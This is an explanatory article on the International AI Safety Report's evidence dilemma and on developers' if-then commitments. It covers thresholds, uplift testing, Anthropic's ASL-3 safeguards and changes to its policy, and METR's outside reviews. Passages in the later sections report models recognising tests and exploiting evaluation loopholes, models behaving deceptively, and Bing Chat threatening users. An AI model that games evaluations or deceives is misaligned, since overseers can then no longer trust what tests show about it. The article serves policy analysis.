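# The International AI Safety Report on if-then commitments and the evidence dilemma

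## What the Report is, and what an if-then commitment is

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Governments commissioned it in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The report covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers try to manage those risks. Two ideas recur in the recent editions. The "evidence dilemma" is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. An "if-then commitment" is a developer's promise to take specified measures if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. The two ideas often appear together because a developer can make such a promise before strong evidence is available.

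### Mandate, editions and authors

The Report's mandate comes from the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, where the countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and credits 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and credits 96. Two shorter Key Updates, published in October and November 2025, covered developments between full editions. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, with contributions from over 100 experts.

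Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, but the panel does not write the text. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers produced the drafts. Outside specialists read the early versions. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, to senior academic advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers took up their comments "where appropriate" and kept full discretion over the content, while the panel gave "technical feedback only". In the interim edition, panel members who still disagreed at the end could have their objections printed. The only printed objection is from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, who found the general tone too negative and wanted more on human rights assessments.

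The countries and companies involved have changed between editions. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first two editions, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. By 2026 the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose safety policies the same edition describes. The reviewers could comment but not make decisions, though their involvement is still relevant when weighing the Report's account of those policies.

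The Report recommends no policy. It is meant to inform policymakers' choices, and it describes if-then commitments without endorsing them. The ministers' forewords are warmer in tone. In one, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, counts "if-then" commitments among the practical approaches to reducing serious failures. A disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions says the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual contributor or of the governments involved. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Bengio, as Chair, nonetheless has ultimate responsibility for the Report. Under either wording, the Report's text is not evidence of Bengio's personal views on company safety policies, nor are Bengio's public remarks findings of the Report.

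The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects alongside more extreme dangers. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This brought the Report's scope closer to that of company safety policies, most of which concern weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI.

### What the interim edition contained

Neither "evidence dilemma" nor "if-then" appears in the body or the glossary of the interim edition. The substance of both is there in outline.

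The International AI Safety Report covered company policies in one short passage, in its chapter on technical ways to reduce risk. It said that developers were increasingly binding their own decisions with voluntary capability thresholds, and cited two documents from 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under such a policy, a specific capability in a model calls for a specific mitigation. The Report noted one advantage of the thresholds, that people can inspect them before anyone has built the capabilities. It also said more work was needed to show that a company that keeps to its thresholds holds risk to an acceptable level, and that anyone can specify the right thresholds in advance.

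The same chapter helps explain the doubts by comparing the AI policies with nuclear regulation. Some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant and to keep it below one in a million. Under the AI policies, the company rather than a public body sets the limit, and defines it by what a model can do rather than by the probability of harm. The Report judged that methods for estimating in numbers how much harm would follow from such an ability were still very immature.

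The interim edition leaves policymakers to judge how much caution to show "in response to risks that remain ambiguous". Biological weapons are one example. The few studies available gave mixed results on whether AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than an internet search would. The interim edition finds no strong evidence that the AI systems of the time posed this risk, but adds that future threats are hard to rule out. It does not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse, for lack of scientific work. It also warns that if regulators wait to close a gap, the fix may be outdated by the time it takes effect. It comes closest to giving advice in its conclusion, which states that the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

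### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The interim edition was ready for the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. The practice it described in one paragraph became an international pledge that same month, when sixteen developers signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK Government on 21 May. Alongside American companies, the signatories included Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Other organisations had joined by February 2025.

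According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised to manage risks effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments. The UK Government's press release is more specific. Each company that had not yet published a safety framework would do so. The framework would specify when a severe risk, if not adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company would do to stay below that threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk below it, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would set the thresholds themselves before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate".

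In Seoul, the governments of 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which could include AI helping to build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That would have moved the way limits are set some way towards the nuclear model.

Under these pledges, companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

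### One commitment, step by step

These frameworks work through if-then commitments, which Bengio and colleagues describe as conditional protocols that trigger a specific response when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. The threshold is a level of a dangerous ability. Their example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If a model can meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying such weapons, then the developer will put in place enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A developer that intends to keep this commitment has a lot to work out.

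An if-then commitment starts with a threat, which specifies who might do harm and how the model would help them. The interim edition separates two ways in which AI could contribute to misuse of the life sciences. It could spread existing knowledge and skill to more people, or it could extend what even experts can do. The novice in the example, who has no specialist training, belongs to the first category. This person would need more than information, because producing the agent, turning it into a weapon and delivering it have historically required hands-on laboratory experience. A careful developer therefore asks which of these steps the model makes easier.

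The difficult word in the threshold is "meaningfully". A model that repeats a textbook adds little to what a library offers, so the comparison has to be with what a novice could do using existing resources such as the internet. How large the improvement must be before it counts as dangerous is a matter of judgement, and the interim edition notes that this is hard to turn into a measurable line. Companies have drawn the line in different ways, and the table gives some examples from the framework versions that the 2026 edition covers.

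| Developer | If a model... | Then the developer will... |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | require security controls and safeguards |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | halt further development until safeguards and security meet a stricter standard |
| Anthropic (AI Safety Level 3) | substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | apply that level's deployment standard, security standard or both |
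| Amazon | has capabilities that could cause significant public harm if misused | withhold public deployment until suitable mitigations are in place |
| Magic | passes set scores on capability benchmarks | run dangerous-capability tests and add protections, or halt development |

Magic, a smaller developer, has the "if" that is easiest to check, because it depends on a numerical benchmark score, while the other conditions require interpretation. But a benchmark is only a proxy for the danger itself, so a high score first leads Magic to do closer testing.

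Testing is the third step. Developers ask the model standard sets of questions and have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, which is called red-teaming. The most direct method for the novice example is an uplift study. Researchers give people a task related to the threat, let some use the model and others only existing resources, and measure the uplift, which is the difference in how well the two groups do. When any of these methods finds no dangerous capability, the result is weaker evidence than it looks, since a red team with little time or limited access can easily miss one.

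For that reason, frameworks often include a safety margin between the level at which a test triggers an alert and the level the company believes to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, has "early warning evaluations" with their own alert thresholds. One reason for the margin is that a model can improve after the test, as users find better ways of prompting it and developers connect it to tools or refine it further. The interim edition cites research in which many such additions improved performance on a given benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. A model that falls just short of the threshold when tested may therefore exceed it some months later without a new training run.

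The trigger is the event that obliges the company to act. It can be proof that the model has crossed the threshold, or something less than proof. In 2025 several developers announced either that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The choice of trigger determines whether a company must add safeguards while it is still uncertain whether the model has crossed the threshold.

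One safeguard is enhanced security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the company's controls. Deployment controls limit who can use the model and what it will answer, through measures such as vetting users or filtering output. Real-time monitoring looks for signs of misuse so that the company can step in. Some frameworks go beyond protective measures. Meta's framework, in the version that the 2026 edition covers, rules out release at a "high" level of risk and calls for development to stop at a "critical" level. Frameworks differ on whether stopping means a pause or the deletion of the weights.

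The last step is to check the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Frameworks commonly require either an analysis of this residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Red-teamers often supply part of the evidence by attacking the protected model. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation or society is willing to accept. In aviation and medical devices, the developer presents its safety case to a regulator that has set the maximum acceptable risk. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision before release.

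## The evidence dilemma: act early or wait for proof

Whoever decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable usually has to decide before much evidence exists. A government considering regulation is in the same position. The International AI Safety Report 2025 named this problem the "evidence dilemma" and described it mainly as one for policymakers.

### The argument in the 2025 edition

Bengio's 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report begins its argument with the pace of progress. Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, even over the coming months. If capabilities jump, the risks can jump too, while evidence about those risks takes longer to arrive. Researchers cannot observe a model's effects on society before its release, developers understand little about how their own models work internally, and companies share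 only part of what they know. Policymakers who act early may therefore choose measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

The International AI Safety Report's example of a risk that emerged in a leap is academic cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. This shows how quickly a harm can spread once everyone has the tool, but it is weaker evidence about the most severe risks. A student needs only a chatbot to cheat, while a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which do not spread as fast as software. Schools can also respond to cheating after it has begun.

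Another case arose between the end of the writing period on 5 December 2024 and the edition's publication in January. OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note about them. On several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, o3 did significantly better than any earlier model. One result was a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. The results suggested that developers could overcome earlier limits through inference scaling, which means letting a trained model use more computing power on each problem.

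Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments. Evidence of those capabilities had arrived within weeks, but there was no public information about what o3 could do in real use, so no one could use it to confirm or rule out major new risks. The note calls research on the safety implications an urgent priority and recommends no policy, although Bengio has personally called for precaution elsewhere.

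The 2025 edition also says that the early warning systems and risk frameworks that companies and governments were building "may reduce this dilemma". These approaches include if-then commitments and requiring developers to show evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues present acting early as riskier in their 2026 report than in their 2025 one. In 2025 they worried mostly about wasted effort. In 2026 they write in the executive summary that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, and in the introduction that the interventions may be "ineffective or even harmful". Entrenchment is worse than wasted effort because an entrenched rule keeps burdening people after they know it doesn't work. The change doesn't extend to the glossary, where policymakers still weigh "ineffective or unnecessary" regulations against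 serious harm.

The two reports also explain the dilemma differently. The 2025 report attributed it to the pace and unpredictability of progress. The 2026 report attributes it to gaps in scientific understanding and to information asymmetries, meaning that developers know things about their training data, safety problems and internal tests that outsiders do not. Policymakers can't close the scientific gaps by mandate, but they can reduce part of the dilemma by requiring companies to disclose information such as test results.

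The dilemma is also why the writers narrowed the edition's scope to emerging risks, where they describe it as "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". Even among emerging risks, the evidence is uneven. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A government considering a law on AI-generated sexual images has evidence that the harm exists, even if it may lack good figures on how common the images are.

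The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not repeat the earlier sentence about frameworks that "may reduce this dilemma" in its executive summary, introduction or conclusion, or in its sections on risk management challenges and practices. Its remedy is instead better evidence, and it aims to ease the problem by setting out what researchers know as concretely as possible and marking the gaps. It also reports that China, the European Union and the United States have begun measures to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, transparency disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The report still discusses safety frameworks at length but calls their effectiveness uncertain.

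### An illustration in numbers

A simple sum helps to show where people disagree. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the Report. Let *p* be the chance of a serious harm if nobody acts, *e* the share of that harm an early measure would avert, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of the measure in the same units. Early action pays when:

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

If there is a 5% chance of a harm of 100 units, early action that averts 40% of that harm prevents 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2 units of expected harm at a cost of 1. The table shows how far each input could change, with the others fixed, before early action only breaks even.

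| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of harm | 5% | 2.5% |
| *e*, share of harm averted | 40% | 20% |
| *H*, size of harm | 100 | 50 |
| *C*, cost of the measure | 1 | 2 |

This compares early action with doing nothing. A more realistic alternative is to wait and act once the evidence is clear. Society then bears the cost of the measure only if the danger turns out to be real. If clear evidence always came in time, waiting would avert the same 2 units of harm at an expected cost of 5% of 1, or 0.05. The net gain would be 1.95, compared with 1 for acting early.

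But waiting works only if clear evidence appears early enough to respond before the harm occurs. Suppose clear evidence appears 6 months before the harm, and a government needs 18 months to draft, pass and enforce a rule. The rule arrives a year late and prevents none of the initial harm. If *q* is the chance that the evidence appears early enough, waiting is worth about 1.95 × *q*, ignoring the cost of rules that come too late. Waiting beats early action only when *q* is above roughly 51%.

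Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this kind of calculation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They first object that nobody can estimate *p*, the chance of an AI catastrophe, from past cases as an insurer does with car accidents, or by working out the odds as a poker player does, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, a tenfold error can reverse the answer. If *p* is 0.5%, the measure averts only 0.2 at a cost of 1, and if *p* is 50%, it averts 20.

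The other inputs are almost as uncertain. The size of the harm depends partly on moral values, since counting all the future lives that extinction would prevent makes the harm outweigh everything else. The cost includes benefits that a rule prevents people from receiving, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reliable way to measure those. They also think that some restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, which would make *e* negative. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well current risk management practices work in the real world. They also observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, which suggests that a long response time is realistic for laws.

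The inputs are too uncertain for this calculation to settle whether a government should act, but it does show that a cheap enough measure can be worthwhile even if the chance of harm is small.

### The case for acting early to get evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions the usual assumption behind waiting, that evidence will accumulate in the meantime, and argues that the evidence which does accumulate is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, patched Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on the problem. Harms such as openly offensive statements are also easier to study than harms such as subtle biases in a model's associations. And a good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches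 contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth.

Companies also have a legal incentive not to document dangers. If an engineer describes a danger in an email, that email may later be used against the company in court, and some lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting such things in writing. Unless the law requires documentation, some of the evidence policymakers are waiting for may never exist.

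Casper and colleagues also point out that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries facing regulation asked for more evidence to delay it. Their paper includes a quiz in which readers guess whether a quotation comes from a 1965 congressional hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action or a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it does not show that the people now asking for evidence are wrong, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating them all as one camp.

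Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including government registration of frontier models, risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place, while the United Kingdom and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

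Casper and colleagues expect the burden on developers to be light, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to some of the most demanding items. That is plausible for those companies but less reassuring for small developers, and the paper gives no cost estimates for either. Casper and colleagues also defend rules that apply above a set level of computing power, arguing that a badly placed threshold would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. But it can also miss a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues warn that inference scaling may weaken thresholds based on training compute, since developers can now improve a model by using more computing power after training.

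### The case against early restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions rather than to early action itself. They especially oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They argue that if only a few companies can build advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will affect all the products that use it. Fewer researchers will also have the deep access that safety research requires. They also object on principle, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

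The essay also describes how early rules might entrench a mistake. Regulators have to sort AI into categories, and they may do so before anyone knows which categories matter. A law might label all AI used in insurance or hiring "high-risk", which would cover both software that decides who gets a job and software that reads scanned forms. Companies would then organise their products around a distinction that made little sense. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this is an argument for flexible regulation, not against regulation altogether.

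*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but calls for a stronger justification when a government restricts an activity before there is clear evidence of harm. One of its examples is encryption. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption went on to support online banking and commerce. Few people could have quantified those benefits when the government first weighed the costs.

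Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restriction gains little time, since publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for instance, improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material or help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

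A few months may be worth more than this suggests. In the example above, three extra months of warning would not be enough to pass a law that takes 18 months, but they could be enough for a software company to fix a vulnerability. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help against cyberattacks in the short run. They also acknowledge that their argument about the slow spread of AI through the economy does not apply to attackers, who do not need to reorganise a business before causing harm. Resilience depends on lawmakers providing money and agencies coordinating, both of which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US federal government has done poorly. Until that changes, a government that rejects restrictions may end up without resilience either.

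### Whether policymakers have to choose

Much of the disagreement depends on what a government proposes to do early. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal policy" should rest on a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the statement too vague to guide anyone and objected that it did not disclose five authors' industry ties. But a duty to report incidents is hardly highly committal, so the two positions are closer than the criticism implies.

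*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), a later paper in *Science* by Bommasani and others, takes up the Report's division between harms already occurring, such as scams and privacy violations, and risks with only partial evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Bommasani and his coauthors suggest that when experts disagree about the less certain risks, policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about the paper, Bommasani describes the aim as avoiding paralysis when high-quality evidence is lacking.

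Narayanan and Kapoor, on the cautious side of the debate, support much the same measures. They list policies that would help whatever happens with AI, including transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protections and early warning systems. Several are also among the 15 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The overlap is less surprising because Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group for both full editions of the Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to both.

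The dilemma is weak for measures of this kind because they cost relatively little and improve later decisions. If incident reporting in the illustration raised the chance of a timely warning from 40% to 60%, the value of waiting would rise from 0.78 to 1.17, more than the value of acting early. A government that had planned to wait would gain 0.39 from the reporting rule, before counting its cost. One that had planned an early restriction would gain 0.17 by waiting instead. Better reporting can therefore strengthen the case for delaying restrictions, so people who dislike restrictions have a reason to support it.

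The dilemma remains for high-stakes decisions that are hard to reverse. If a government lets a developer publish a model's weights and the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall them. If it blocks the release, it gives up research and commercial benefits on the basis of tests that do not reliably predict real-world risk. More incident reports may not help in time, since the first clear evidence of a catastrophic misuse could be the event itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect some disagreement about AI risk to persist whatever the new evidence, because it comes from different worldviews. A government can still respond faster by deciding in advance which findings would lead to which measures, and if-then commitments apply the same idea to companies.

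## If-then commitments as a way through: the case and the record

### The case for agreeing in advance

Holden Karnofsky set out an early and detailed case for if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The year before, he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop the idea. He argues that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects a model to coach novices through building a biological weapon next year should welcome a company's promise to have safeguards in place at that point. Someone who thinks this will never happen gives up little by agreeing to the same promise, because if they are right, the company will pay for little beyond the tests.

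In Karnofsky's example, the user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them. If it can't do this, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

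In the previous section's invented example, an early measure cost 1 unit and averted 2 units of expected harm, a net gain of 1. Suppose a company instead commits to applying the measure only if a test raises an alarm. If there is a 20% chance of an alarm and the test never misses a real danger, the expected cost falls to 0.2 and the net gain rises to 1.8. But if the test catches only half of the real dangers, the net gain drops to 0.8, which is worse than acting early. With these numbers, the commitment is better than acting early only if the test catches more than 60% of real dangers.

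Karnofsky also hoped that evaluators would know what to test for, companies could plan their security hiring years ahead, and regulators could later adopt whatever had worked. He thought regulation might follow in as little as two years or so. But he wrote that voluntary commitments alone would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

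### How the Report judges the frameworks

The 2025 International AI Safety Report was more reserved. It accepted that developers can measure capability thresholds, at least in part, but cautioned that "capability assessment is not a full risk assessment". The risk from a model that can explain how to make a pathogen also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether its safeguards hold and how well hospitals could respond. The report also noted that developers often decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable.

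The 2025 edition describes two alternatives, one of which is to require a safety case. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't go ahead until it has made a convincing argument that the system is safe. A simple if-then commitment lets a company go ahead unless its tests show a danger, so it would permit a release on ambiguous evidence that a safety case requirement would block.

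The other alternative is for a public body to set a numerical risk limit, as in nuclear regulation, so that the company would no longer choose how much risk to tolerate.

The same edition lists "as low as reasonably practicable" among the tools that AI developers could borrow from other industries. Under this principle, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Unlike a threshold, the principle still applies when the risk is below a set limit. A developer with a cheap filter for dangerous biology questions would have to use it even if its model had not reached the company's threshold.

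In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues compare the companies' frameworks side by side. Few frameworks set explicit numerical limits on risk, and there was no standard external audit.

### The safeguards of 2025

The best-documented case of an if-then commitment being triggered came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had not shown that its model was dangerous. In practice, Anthropic and the other developers that added safeguards as a precaution that year had moved some way towards the logic of a safety case.

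The main safeguard at Anthropic was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, describes how much work this took. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions and made sure partners selling the models ran the same classifiers. He believes Anthropic would not have become this resistant to misuse without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

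Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, since he advised on the policy and later led its revision. But the episode shows that a written commitment can lead a company to do demanding work across many departments before anyone has proved the danger.

Anthropic's experience with its threshold for AI research and development is less encouraging. Under its old policy, the threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would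 like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, which was AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. It also dropped the promise to write an affirmative case. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. By its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had updated the threshold again.

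In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

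The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2026) extends the worry about moving thresholds. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have since done these things or come close. No company made that commitment, and someone writing in 2020 might have defined deception more narrowly. Still, people can get used to a capability that would have alarmed them a few years earlier, and writing down a threshold in advance helps only if the company doesn't revise it as its models get close.

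### What tests can rule out

Most tests for dangerous capabilities are easier than the real task, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Karnofsky explains in a Carnegie Endowment paper that a model that fails an easy biology test is unlikely to be much help with the harder job of making a weapon. If the model passes, evaluators lose that reassurance, but they still haven't shown that it is dangerous.

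Anthropic's models have reached this point. Anthropic (2026) reports that they pass most of the quick biology tests and calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies end. More than nine months after the ASL-3 safeguards went live, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

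Tests of software skill have run into a similar limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR needed evidence beyond the tests to judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

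Another difficulty is the evaluation gap, the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. In its August report, Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

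A company can allow for weak tests by acting before it is sure. This is reasonable when the safeguard is affordable, as Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures were. It is much harder when the promised response is to stop development, because the company could lose its place in the market over a false alarm.

### Who checks the companies

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. These failures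 are small, and Anthropic disclosed them, but it alone judged how much they mattered.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. In August 2026 the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap is more troubling than a late evaluation because classifiers are central to the safeguards that Anthropic counts as the policy's main success.

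Outside review has grown during 2026, mostly through METR. METR (2026) first reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of that assessment, which covered the risk of AI agents inside the companies operating outside the companies' control.

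The most critical assessment came in October, from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. This section of Anthropic's August report was structured much like a safety case. It made a series of claims to support the conclusion that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will gradually disappear as the models become more capable.

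Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

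### The promise to halt

In 2024 all three leading developers had some form of written promise to stop, which Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. Anthropic would pause deployment and development as needed to keep its commitments. Google DeepMind's version was looser. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests.

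Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that language. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now lists security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights only as a recommendation for the industry.

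Anthropic gives several reasons. It says ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also says some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the strongest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead.

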